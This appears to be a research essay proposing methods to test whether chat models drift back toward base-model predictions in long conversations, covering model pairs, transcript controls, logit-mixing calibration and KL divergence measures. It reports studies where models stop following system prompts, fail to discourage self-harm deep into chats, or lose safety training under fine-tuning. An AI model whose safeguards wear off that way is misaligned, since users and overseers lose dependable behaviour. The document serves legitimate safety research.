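# Testing whether long-context drift in chat models moves outputs toward base-model distributions

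## What it would mean for a chat model to revert to its base model

Chat models, the language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can behave differently late in a long conversation than they did at its start. Any such change is called drift, whatever its direction or cause. Developers make a chat model by further training a base model, a network that only predicts how a text continues. One proposed explanation for drift, called reversion, is that a long conversation gradually undoes the effect of this further training. Researchers who have both models can test this by running the same conversation through each and comparing the predictions.

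### From text predictor to chat model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every token $x$ in its vocabulary given the context $c$, which is all the text so far. These probabilities form the next-token distribution, written $P(x \mid c)$. To produce text, a program draws a token from the distribution, appends it to the context and repeats. The model's parameters stay fixed while people chat with it, so any change in the distribution between the first turn and the hundredth must come from the context.

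A base model gets its parameters from pretraining on books, news, code, forum threads and other text, and it has no particular tendency to answer questions. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, reports an example from the OpenAI researcher Jan Leike. Given the line "Please explain the moon landing to a six-year old", the base model GPT-3 might well continue with "Please explain climate change to a six-year old", as though the text were a list of such requests. A chat model given the same line explains Apollo 11 in simple words. Newer base models still continue a prompt instead of answering it. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) describes a prompt that asks for a creative solution to the troubles of Clara, an overworked student. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B added another question about what Clara should do,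 and the base version of Gemma 3 12B added a note on how the solution would earn marks.

A base model can often still answer questions. GPT-3 answered one question about a piece of code roughly half the time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) places three worked question-and-answer pairs before the real question, which makes an answer the likely continuation.

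Post-training makes a model answer prompts by default. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the early method. People write demonstrations of good replies, and the model trains on them. People then rank alternative outputs, and a reward model fitted to those rankings guides reinforcement learning. The resulting helpful character is the Assistant persona.

A chat model receives a conversation as one continuous text in a fixed format called the chat template. In the typical template shown in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026), one marker opens the user's turn, another closes it, and a third opens an assistant's turn that the model has to complete. Base models may never have learned these markers. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) therefore uses plain text to prompt the base version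 of Llama 3.1 8B, and in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) chat-formatted prompts made a small Qwen3 base model produce gibberish. Giving both models the same transcript therefore takes some care, because otherwise the comparison will mostly measure the effect of unfamiliar markers.

### Two senses of reversion

The phrase "reverting to the base model" can describe two quite different events.

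In one sense, a chat model reverts to its base model (the checkpoint from which developers trained it) if its predictions move toward the base model's as a conversation grows. Researchers can test this by comparing the two models' distributions, $P_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid c)$ and $P_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid c)$, given the same long transcript $c$. KL divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another, can measure the gap.

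In the other event, the model leaves the conversation and produces something like a web page or a source file. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) collects examples. When users asked an AI assistant to repeat a word such as "company" many times, the output eventually broke down into text resembling pretraining data. Claude Opus 4.5, given only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, continued with a Python script that calls Anthropic's API. Claude Opus 4.6, given a request for a poem about cats without any chat formatting, wrote the closing metadata of a Jupyter notebook, a file format for code. The last two cases involve hardly any context, so they show that base-like prediction survives post-training, but not that longer context brings it out.

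When a chat model stops writing dialogue, the change is easy to spot, but it is poor evidence that the model's outputs match its base model's. After fifty turns of dialogue, a competent base model would normally predict more dialogue. A chat model that starts writing a recipe blog post at that point has departed from both its chat training and its base model's prediction.

By contrast, a chat model could match its base model exactly without the user noticing. By turn fifty, the context holds forty-nine polite, competent replies, and the most likely continuation for a good text predictor is a fiftieth. Developers relied on this effect before post-training became standard. Marks and colleagues recount that in 2021 Askell and colleagues got a rudimentary assistant out of a base model by placing fourteen sample conversations ahead of the user's request. A long chat with good replies has the same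 effect, so the base model, conditioned on that transcript, also continues as a good assistant.

Reversion can only be seen where the two models' predictions for the same text still differ. Marks and colleagues describe one such case. They wrote a user's message saying that the model would work out a dice probability if a coin landed heads, and write a script for poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. They cut the message off just before the result and let the model complete it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 put 88% on heads and 1% on tails, while its base model typically stayed near an even split over fifty variants. If such a preference faded toward 50% deep into a conversation while the base model's prediction stayed the same, that would be a sign of reversion, even if the chat model's replies still read like a normal assistant's. Nobody appears to have run this test deep into a conversation.

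### Four hypotheses about drift

Drift research has mostly measured something other than reversion to the base model. In *Drift No More?* (2025), a test model and a reference model, for instance a larger one, process the same growing conversation, and drift is the divergence between their predictions at each turn. The paper disputes the common assumption that this divergence must keep growing, and treats it as something that can settle at an equilibrium. Whether it grows or settles, the divergence measures how far a model has moved from good behaviour, but not what the model has moved toward. There are at least four candidates.

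If the reversion hypothesis is correct, the chat model's distribution should move toward that of its paired base model on the same transcript, and the habits that post-training installed should weaken. The text should stay fluent, since base models also produce fluent text.

Generic degradation is a loss of quality that brings the model no closer to competent base-model behaviour. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) reports a clear case, in which the same 90 seconds of audio was played once after a fresh start and once after a long conversation, with the decoding settings and position indices held constant. Entropy, which measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, was 0.28 in the fresh run and 7.76 after the long conversation. Even if the unit is bits, 7.76 corresponds to an even choice among some two hundred options. A model in that state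 is predicting very little, unlike a working base model. Text models can hold up better. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o retained all twelve planted facts through at least 140 turns, and a DeepSeek model did so through 200. This tested only recall, so a model might pass even if its manner or its refusals changed.

The third possibility is that the model returns to its trained default persona. This applies when an operator has assigned a role or rule, usually in a system prompt, the instructions placed before the first turn. For example, a model told to reply in French might answer helpfully in English after some rounds. It no longer follows the instruction, but it still behaves as it was post-trained to. This hypothesis predicts movement toward the same chat model's behavior in a fresh context with no system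 prompt. It makes no prediction about conversations in which nobody assigned a role or rule.

Last, the model may shift to a character that is neither the default Assistant nor what the base model would have predicted. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how Assistant-like its current persona is. According to Marks and colleagues' summary of the work, some kinds of conversation, including emotional ones, pushed models away from the Assistant end of that direction.

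An older experiment shows how hard these are to tell apart by behaviour alone. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds, each under its own system prompt. At each round they swapped in a probe question and scored the answer with a small program, for example one that estimated the probability that the answer was in French. Over 200 conversations, the model under test gradually stopped following its own prompt, which fits a return to the default. It also began to follow its partner's prompt, which fits a shift of character. But a text predictor continuing a transcript would also be expected to copy the other speaker, so the second finding fits reversion as well. Only the paired base model's predictions on the same transcripts could separate the two readings,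 and the study did not use them.

### Reasons to expect reversion, and their limits

In 2022, OpenAI said that post-training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, and described its effect as unlocking abilities GPT-3 already had. That share has probably risen, since post-training grew substantially during 2025. Still, thinking of post-training as a small correction to a much larger prior makes it natural to suspect that the correction can wear off.

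*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known support for that suspicion. It uses the term "elasticity" for the tendency of a post-trained model to go back toward its pretraining distribution under further fine-tuning. The theoretical argument treats a model as a compressor of all its training data. Further training on a small new dataset worsens the fit to each older dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size, much as the softer of two linked springs stretches further. Alignment degrades first because alignment data is tiny next to pretraining data.

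Two sets of experiments support this. In the first, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama base models, saved successive checkpoints, and trained earlier checkpoints on the outputs of later ones and later checkpoints on the outputs of earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier outputs gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the margin ranged from clear (0.1666 against 0.2346) to negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). In the second, they trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. In models with more of the first training, scores for positivity or safety fell faster before levelling off. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

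Ji and colleagues interpret the levelling off as arrival near the pretraining distribution. But their scores came from sentiment and safety classifiers, and a model can score like its base model without predicting like it. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, checked this directly. They trained models in one direction, reversed the training until the behavioural score returned to its baseline, and then measured the probability the models assigned to the first set of training data. In one safety run with Gemma-2-2B, the base model's average log-probability per token was −1.376. After 128 steps of safety training and a full behavioural reversal it was −1.152, and after 1,024 steps and a reversal it was −1.041. It never returned to the base model's value in any task or seed. Some of that gap may come from the reversal stage, which used text from the same domain,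 but this does not easily explain why the gap grew with the length of the original training. The gap also seems to affect later training, since models with more of the original training relearned it faster. Huang and colleagues call their result compatible with elasticity but argue that a pull toward pretraining cannot fully explain it. They limit their theory to supervised fine-tuning on modest amounts of data.

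The larger problem in applying these results to drift is that both papers study training. Every reversion they report came from changing the model's parameters, which a conversation doesn't do. Elasticity therefore makes reversion under long context conceivable only by analogy.

A more direct argument starts from the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues propose as a general account of AI assistants. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. There is decent evidence that the Assistant draws on characters learned in pretraining. In *The Assistant Axis*, steering two base models along the Assistant direction made their completions increasingly describe therapists, consultants and other helpful humans; the association with being an AI comes later, in post-training. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports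 that fine-tuning on third-person stories about human characters can transfer those characters' traits to the Assistant. If the Assistant inherits its values from such material, as *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) also assumes, there is a case for alignment pretraining, which means choosing pretraining data so that the base model already has good dispositions.

In its strictest version, which Marks and colleagues discuss without endorsing, fine-tuning merely reweights the characters a text might come from. Reversion then follows almost by arithmetic. Compare the Assistant $A$ with some rival character $h$ after a context of tokens $c_1, \dots, c_n$:

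$$\log \frac{P(A \mid c)}{P(h \mid c)} = \log \frac{P(A)}{P(h)} + \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(c_t \mid A, c_{<t})}{P(c_t \mid h, c_{<t})}$$

Post-training changes only the first term on the right, which is a constant. The sum comes from the conversation, is the same for the chat model and the base model, and can grow with every turn. Given enough consistent evidence, the sum outweighs the constant, and both models assign most of their probability to the same speaker. If the assistant has behaved well throughout, that speaker is the Assistant, and the match is the invisible kind. Enough lapses in the transcript make it a worse-behaved character instead.

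The strict version is probably false. The coin-flip preference is hard to explain if the model is a pure text predictor, and Marks and colleagues cite studies in which a small share of internal features, some tied to refusal, appeared only in post-trained models. The chat template is another obstacle because its markers cue the Assistant again at every turn. Experiments are needed to determine how much of the arithmetic still holds given these complications.

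The remaining argument concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model weights earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. Li and colleagues tracked the share of attention that went to the system prompt in LLaMA2-7B. It stayed roughly level within a turn and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. They hypothesized that this decay causes drift, and a method that forced attention back onto the prompt did improve stability, though it somewhat reduced general performance. Their plot shows a single attention head in a model with a window of 4,096 tokens, which is very short by current standards. Also, post-training changes the model's parameters, which act on every token however long the conversation gets and however little attention the system prompt receives. A chat model that attends less to its instructions should behave as it does without instructions, which is as the Assistant.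 Attention decay is therefore better evidence for a return to this default persona than for reversion to the base model.

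## Choosing model pairs, conversations and controls

A test for reversion needs a chat model and its base model, long transcripts to give both models, and questions that the two answer differently. It also needs controls, because a long context can change a model's answers in ways unrelated to the base model.

### The pair

The measurements require full next-token probabilities from both checkpoints, so both have to be public. This excludes the commercial models used in many drift studies.

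The released base should also be the checkpoint from which post-training started, and model names are an unreliable guide to this. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) traces several chat models to their bases, including Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, whose base has the older label Olmo-3-1125-32B. *Coopshift* (2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions in seven model families, and the base it lists for Nemotron is Qwen3. Alibaba's Qwen team describes Qwen3.5-9B-Base as "pre-trained only", but the overview on the model card also lists post-training as a training stage. If the base is wrong, part of the gap between the two models does not come from post-training, and that part would remain even if the chat model reverted completely to its true base.

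Base models are now trained in several stages. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, midtraining on 100 billion, and a long-context extension on another 50 or 100 billion, after which the models handle contexts of up to 65,000 tokens. The base model to pair with the chat model is the checkpoint from the end of the last stage. An earlier checkpoint might break down at 30,000 tokens while the chat model still worked, and the comparison would then measure that breakdown rather than drift. The older OLMo 2 pairs have a context window of only 4,096 tokens, which is too short for this test.

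Several current families look suitable. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describe releases with separate checkpoints for the stages of post-training. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions, including pairs from Gemma 3 and Qwen3. In the table, SFT is supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, DPO is direct preference optimization (training on pairs of better and worse answers), and RL is reinforcement learning.

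| Family | Public checkpoints | Point to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Base; SFT, DPO and final versions of a chat line and a reasoning line | Use the base that follows long-context extension |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Base; SFT, DPO and final chat model | The base has the older version number |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Base, SFT, RL, DPO, final | A template setting switches reasoning on or off |
| Instella-MoE | Pretraining, midtraining, long-context extension, SFT, DPO, RL | Several checkpoints could pass for "the base" |
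| Gemma 3 4B and 12B, Qwen3 8B | Base and final only | No intermediate stages |

Intermediate checkpoints are worth including because they can help show which stages of training a conversation has weakened. If a chat model's predictions deep in a conversation move toward the SFT checkpoint and stop there, the conversation has weakened only the effects of training after SFT. The public suite of models for research on alignment pretraining provides more pairs.

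Small technical differences can also look like drift. When Laubrock ran one model in half precision on two types of GPU, scores for single items differed by up to 0.10 nats (the unit of log-probability with natural logarithms). Researchers should therefore run both models on the same hardware and repeat a few runs to measure how much scores vary when nothing has changed.

### Showing a chat to a base model

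Laubrock gave base and post-trained models an identical plain-text prompt. He also ran the post-trained models with their chat templates, but marked comparisons between a post-trained model with a template and a base model without one as confounded. A reversion test should likewise give both models the same plain text, with the transcript written as a script with speaker labels.

In plain text, though, a chat model may already be somewhat base-like at the first turn, which leaves less drift to find. Laubrock cites earlier work suggesting that much of what chat training adds is concentrated at the template's special tokens, which plain text lacks. Reversion in plain text might also never occur in a real product, where the template keeps prompting the model to act as the Assistant. The best remedy is to run both models in both formats. The distances between the models within each format are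 the main result, and the difference between the chat model's two runs shows how much the template matters at each length. If the base model produces only gibberish with the template, its templated run has to be dropped.

The reasoning mode also needs a fixed setting. *Apertus 1.5* makes reasoning a flag in the chat template, so an unchecked default would change the prompt for only one model. Reasoning may also change the drift itself. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning removed models' tendency to repeat errors from their own history. Turning reasoning off is simplest, because the next token is then part of the answer.

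### A ladder of context lengths

The same probe question should follow contexts of several lengths. For a pair with a 65,000-token window, the lengths might be 0, 500, 2,000, 8,000, 32,000 and 50,000 tokens. They should be closest together at the short end, since some models change within the first few turns. The longest context should leave some room below the window limit, as the dialogues in *Persistent Personas?* (2025) did.

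*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used chats from 18 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots, and put increasing numbers of earlier messages in front of a stretch of conversation. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 extra messages.

Adding text at the front keeps the last few turns the same at every context length, so a change in the answer cannot come from a new topic just before the question. Cutting one conversation at successively later points is closer to how chats grow, but it changes the recent text along with the length. Moore and colleagues also dropped any sample with too few earlier messages for its assigned length. A reversion test can be stricter and use only transcripts long enough for the longest context, so that every length includes the same conversations.

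### Keeping the transcript fixed

If each model writes its own half of the conversation, the two models soon respond to different texts, so comparing their distributions gives little evidence about drift. In *Coopshift*, models played cooperation games for 200 rounds and saw either the last 2 rounds or the last 40. The longer history lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points after SFT and 11 points in fully post-trained models. With 40 rounds visible, the post-trained models cooperated less than their bases on average in all six two-choice games. This may not be evidence against reversion, which should bring them level with the base, because each checkpoint played in groups with copies of itself and so produced its own history. One early defection can provoke others, and the final difference may reflect this feedback more than the effect of a long context.

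Moore and colleagues avoided this by replaying recorded conversations. They gave the model the original transcript up to a user's message, then scored its reply and discarded it. The next test used the original transcript again.

Even when the transcript is fixed, models imitate the earlier replies in it. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a model's past errors led to more errors, and Gemma 3 12B did better when it saw only its most recent turns. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, found that hallucinations and quirks of style also carry over. When they replaced earlier replies with one-sentence summaries, new replies became about 25% shorter.

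Length alone does not explain such effects. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed users' messages after replacing the assistant's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". In a subset built to control for length, scores on a 0 to 1 scale rose by 0.069 with a single "Acknowledged" and by 0.068 when they repeated the word to match the length of each original reply.

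Imitation is a serious confound. After several careless answers, the chat model and the base model may both predict another careless answer. The transcript's content then shrinks the distance between them, even if the transcript is short. Moore and colleagues handled a similar problem statistically, by separating the number of earlier messages from the amount of the same behavior in earlier replies. Each additional 100 messages still raised delusional responses by about 4 percentage points.

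A more direct approach is to make several versions of each transcript. In a clean version, the chat model writes every reply in a fresh context and reviewers remove any lapses. Another version has lapses planted at known points. If the chat model moves toward the base model only when there are lapses to copy, length is not the cause. Pasted documents also need a separate condition, because a web page or source file resembles pretraining data and gives both models something obvious to continue.

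### Questions that separate the two models

*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) cites evidence that base models and their aligned versions largely agree on the next token. The distance between them, averaged over a whole reply, mostly reflects agreement about grammar and topic. A better measurement uses chosen points where post-training changed the model's predictions.

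Researchers should choose probes on which the chat model in a fresh context and the base model after the long transcript give different answers, because a probe can't reveal drift toward the base model if the two already agree. They should choose the probes on one set of transcripts and measure drift on another. Some gaps that look large in the first set will be large partly by chance, and those will shrink when measured again even if the chat model has not moved toward the base model.

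Questions with a fixed set of answers are the easiest to score. Laubrock measured the probabilities of two permitted answers and averaged them over both orders of the options. He excluded conditions in which a model assigned the two answers a combined probability below 30%. On one task, the combined probability was only 18% and 25% for the Gemma 3 base models, so the relative probabilities of the two answers were a poor guide to what the models would have written.

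The best probes are tasks on which reversion and degradation predict different results. Several base models did badly on true-or-false questions about negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and post-training fixed this, so a decline deep in a conversation would fit either hypothesis. But post-training made models worse, on average, at judging whether a human or an AI had written a text. If a chat model got better at this as its context grew, degradation would be a poor explanation. The model would have to start above chance, because a model that scores below chance also improves if it degrades into guessing. Laubrock's texts are not public, so this probe would need new ones.

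### ContextEcho

The best existing example of a controlled drift study is *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether coding assistants keep their usual manner through long sessions. Donors gave the researchers 57 real sessions with Claude Code and Codex CLI, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, ranging from 28 to 2,484 user turns. At set points, they copied the session so far, added an unrelated question, recorded the answer and discarded the copy so that the question could not affect later measurements.

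The test used 25 questions, including "What's your favorite programming language and why?" Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like) and was not told which condition the answer came from. Each real context had a filler control of "lorem ipsum"-style placeholder text with the same number of characters and the same turn structure. The drift score is the average rating after filler minus the average rating after the real session. After filler, Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically said that it had no personal preferences, but at one point in the real session it chose Python and gave its reasons.

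In the largest comparison, Ding and colleagues ran 23 models from ten organizations through one session of 1,242 turns and tested nearly all of them at 12 stages. On the five questions about coding, 17 of the 23 lost at least 0.30 points. Kimi K2.6 lost 1.00, but it was tested at only one stage. Command R7B gained 0.15. Drift often appeared early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had lost 0.68 points after one step of the session. Sonnet 4.6 had barely changed at step 5 but had lost 0.68 by step 25, while Opus 4.1 showed no clear drift through step 1,500.

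Two checks support the finding. The first uses a program instead of a judge to count hedging phrases, expressive phrases, dashes and paragraph breaks, measure length, and note whether the answer commits to a named favorite. The main axis of variation in these features correlated with the judge's scores. The second is a set of factual questions, such as 7 times 8. For 21 of 22 models, scores on these questions were the same after filler as after the real session, so the models had not simply stopped working.

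The size of the drift is less certain. Claude Sonnet 5's score from the main judge fell by 0.165 points over all 57 sessions. Other judges' scores differed even in the direction of the change, and the combined estimate from a Claude judge and a GPT judge was indistinguishable from zero. Comparing base and chat probabilities avoids this problem because it needs no judge.

The loss measured in the study also depends on the filler. In the 57-session data, it was 0.684 points relative to no earlier conversation but 0.200 relative to lorem ipsum. If those averages are comparable, about 70% of the drop from a fresh context also occurs with meaningless text. But shuffled passages and unrelated real sessions moved the scores about as far as the actual session did, so an unrelated conversation is not a neutral filler. A reversion test should include a fresh context, meaningless filler and an unrelated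 conversation, all with the same probes. Filler lengths should be matched in tokens, since Latin-like text usually takes more tokens per character than English. Filler is harder to design for a base model, which will predict more lorem ipsum after lorem ipsum, so the filler should end with a few ordinary turns that are the same in every condition.

ContextEcho's 23-model comparison used contexts of about 30,000 characters, perhaps 7,500 tokens, so later points tested later material rather than longer contexts. A replication with untruncated sessions also found no growth in drift. All 23 models read a transcript that Claude had produced, and nobody has tested how they drift in conversations they produced themselves.

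Most importantly, Ding and colleagues did not include a base model in their comparison. A base model continuing a friendly coding session might well name a favorite language, so the loss of hedging is consistent with reversion toward base-model behavior, but it is equally consistent with imitation of the transcript's tone. Running the protocol on Olmo 3 7B and giving its base model the same contexts would help separate these explanations.

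### Calibration on known cases

Before anyone applies a measure of reversion to real conversations, it should pass a test on cases with a known answer. Researchers can create reversion artificially by mixing the two models' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. If $w$ is the base model's share, the mixed distribution is

$$P_w(x \mid c) \propto P_{\text{chat}}(x \mid c)^{1-w}\, P_{\text{base}}(x \mid c)^{w}$$

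With $w = 0$ this is the chat model and with $w = 1$ the base model.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, showed why such a mixture resembles weaker post-training. A common form of reinforcement learning maximizes a reward $r$ minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from a reference model. The ideal result is proportional to $P_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$. Mixing in a share $w$ of the reference changes this to $P_{\text{ref}}\, e^{(1-w)r/\beta}$, the ideal result of the same training with penalty strength $\beta/(1-w)$. An even mixture therefore corresponds to twice the penalty. This equivalence is exact for whole responses and approximate when mixing token by token, but in experiments the mixed models behaved very much like retrained ones.

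Their example, a request for help making a fake credit card, shows the effect. The reference version of Zephyr-7B gave instructions. With one-sixth of the weight on the aligned model, the reply condemned crime and then offered a general overview. The fully aligned model advised against it. Their reference was an SFT model, but they note that a pretrained model can be used instead. The mixture would then approximate weaker post-training less closely, because SFT does not follow this formula, but the mixing proportions would still be known.

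*To Intervene or Not* (2026) mixes the two models by averaging their probabilities instead of their logits. Suppose the chat model gives an answer 98% probability and the base model gives it 50%. An even mixture of logits gives 87.5%, while an even mixture of probabilities gives 74%. We would expect averaged probabilities from a model that is unsure which of two characters is speaking. Nobody knows which form real reversion would take, so a measure should work for both.

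Stop tokens need care because a chat model ends its turn where a base model may end a document. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), which mixes a chat model with another model, pairs the chat model's end-of-turn token with the other model's stop token and discards all other special tokens. To save time, it also mixes only the 16 highest logits from each model. This is enough for generating text, but a divergence calculation needs the full vocabulary.

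To create known degradation, researchers can add random noise to a model's weights or internal activations. Laubrock used a similar control when he pushed activations in a direction of interest, also pushing them equally far in random directions. Mixing logits is an established technique, and *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) changed a large model's output logits instead of training the model. But nobody appears to have calibrated a drift measure with mixing or noise, so the procedure below is a proposal.

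The first tests use short contexts, where the chat model has had little chance to drift, and mixtures with $w$ at 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Each mixture is paired with a noisy copy of the chat model, with the noise adjusted until the copy's KL divergence from the original chat model equals the mixture's. Both have then changed by the same amount, but the mixture has moved toward the base model and the noisy copy in no particular direction. A good measure should recover something close to $w$ for the mixture and close to zero for the noisy copy. A measure that cannot distinguish the two is not ready for use on real conversations. The measure should also be tried on mixtures with added noise, since a real conversation could bring both kinds of change, and on the longer filler contexts, where it may fail even if it worked on short ones.

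## Measuring the distance to the base model as the context grows

A reversion test measures the distance between the chat model's and the base model's next-token distributions at each context length. KL divergence is the usual choice, but its value depends on which model comes first in the formula and on the source of the reply that both models score.

### The distance at one token

After a context $c$, the KL divergence of the chat model from the base model is

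$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{chat}} \,\|\, P_{\text{base}}) = \sum_{x} P_{\text{chat}}(x \mid c)\, \log \frac{P_{\text{chat}}(x \mid c)}{P_{\text{base}}(x \mid c)}$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the chat model from the base model is a sum over every token in the vocabulary. Each term is the logarithm of the chat model's probability divided by the base model's, weighted by the chat model's probability. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

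Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reply to a question in a fresh context can begin in only three ways:

| | Assistant-style opener | Plain continuation | Garbage token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh chat model | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Fresh base model | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.04 |

The divergence is then

$$0.70 \ln\tfrac{0.70}{0.10} + 0.28 \ln\tfrac{0.28}{0.86} + 0.02 \ln\tfrac{0.02}{0.04} \approx 1.362 - 0.314 - 0.014 \approx 1.03 \text{ nats}$$

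Single terms can be negative, though the total cannot. Here the opener accounts for all of the positive part.

Putting the base model first gives $\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{base}} \| P_{\text{chat}}) \approx 0.80$ nats for the same probabilities, because the base model's probabilities are now the weights. The two directions are sensitive to different effects of post-training. KL(chat‖base) is large when the chat model gives high probability to tokens that the base model rarely produces, such as an assistant's stock phrases. KL(base‖chat) is large when the chat model gives almost no probability to tokens that the base model is reasonably likely to produce.

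The direction of the KL divergence matters most for suppressed behavior. Suppose the base model gives a 10% probability to a token that begins harmful instructions, and the chat model gives it one in a million. That token adds about 1.15 nats to KL(base‖chat) and almost nothing to KL(chat‖base). If a long conversation raised the chat model's probability to 1%, KL(base‖chat) would fall by about 0.9 nats, while KL(chat‖base) would hardly move. A test that used only KL(chat‖base) could miss the change that safety researchers care about most.

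Machine-learning papers call the two directions of KL divergence "forward" and "reverse". *E$^2$-OPSD* (2026) gives the usual account, in which forward KL puts the target distribution first and penalizes a model for missing things the target would produce, while reverse KL penalizes it for producing things the target would not. Either model in a reversion test could count as the target, so writing out the order of the distributions is safer.

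### From one token to a whole reply

The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the log-ratio for a whole reply is a sum of log-ratios for single tokens. This gives a chain rule for KL divergence, which Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, use to connect single tokens with complete texts. For a reply $y$ of $T$ tokens,

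$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{reply}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_{\text{chat}}} \left[ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid c, y_{<t}) \,\|\, P_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid c, y_{<t})\big) \right]$$

We can estimate KL(chat‖base) by having the chat model write many replies, summing the divergence over the positions in each reply, and averaging the sums. The replies have to come from the first model in the KL expression. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) makes the same point about training, where each direction of KL needs samples from a different model. *Features as Rewards* (2026) follows this rule, computing KL(base‖trained) on text by the base model and KL(trained‖base) on text by the trained model.

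Researchers can also score text that neither model wrote. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) took 25 question-and-reply pairs from an existing dataset and ran base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B over the same replies. This measures how much the models' predictions differ on those replies, but not the divergence between the replies they would generate themselves, because the dataset's text may contain sequences that neither model would produce.

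Text that neither model generated can also disturb both models' predictions. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens. When random tokens replaced a model's own words, the branching factor jumped in both base and aligned models, then fell again as the model continued writing. A person's reply is far less strange than random tokens, but its unfamiliar style might still account for some of the measured distance.

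Still, using a fixed set of replies prevents changes in the replies from affecting the distance. If the chat model writes a new reply at every context length, it might answer most questions late in a coding session with "Done, all tests pass". The chat and base models may agree closely on how that sentence ends, so the distance could fall even if they still disagreed as much as before about the original, longer reply.

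A good design therefore uses both new replies and a fixed set of replies. New replies sampled from each model at each context length give estimates of the two KL divergences. Both models also score the fixed set at every length. This set could combine replies the chat model wrote in fresh contexts with some written by people. If the distance measured on the fixed set falls as the context grows, changed wording cannot be the cause.

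### Other measures of distance

*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compares base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, and uses Jensen-Shannon divergence instead of KL. The calculation compares each model with the average of the two, $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_{\text{chat}} + P_{\text{base}})$:

$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{chat}} \| M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{base}} \| M)$$

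The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two models is the same whichever model comes first, and it never exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats. It stays finite even when one model gives a token zero probability, whereas KL can become infinite. This helps when software returns only the most likely tokens from each model, since a token on one list may be missing from the other.

Two simpler measures use only the chat model's most probable token. Base rank is that token's rank under the base model, and base probability is the probability the base model assigns to it. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) found that in most positions the aligned model's most probable token was among the base model's top five.

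The measures react differently to extreme cases. The table below repeats the three-token example and adds a second base model, which gives the opener a probability of 0.001 and the plain continuation 0.959.

| Measure | Base gives the opener 0.10 | Base gives the opener 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| KL(chat‖base) | 1.03 | 4.23 |
| KL(base‖chat) | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Base rank of the chat model's favorite | 2 | 3 |
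| Base probability of that token | 0.10 | 0.001 |

KL(chat‖base) quadruples because of one unlikely token. In a reply of several hundred tokens, a few positions like this can dominate the average. Jensen-Shannon divergence limits their influence, but it flattens near its maximum, so it may barely change when a chat model that starts very far from its base moves part of the way back. Base rank is even coarser. If the opener's base probability rose from 0.10 to 0.40, with the increase taken from the plain continuation, the opener's rank would stay at 2.

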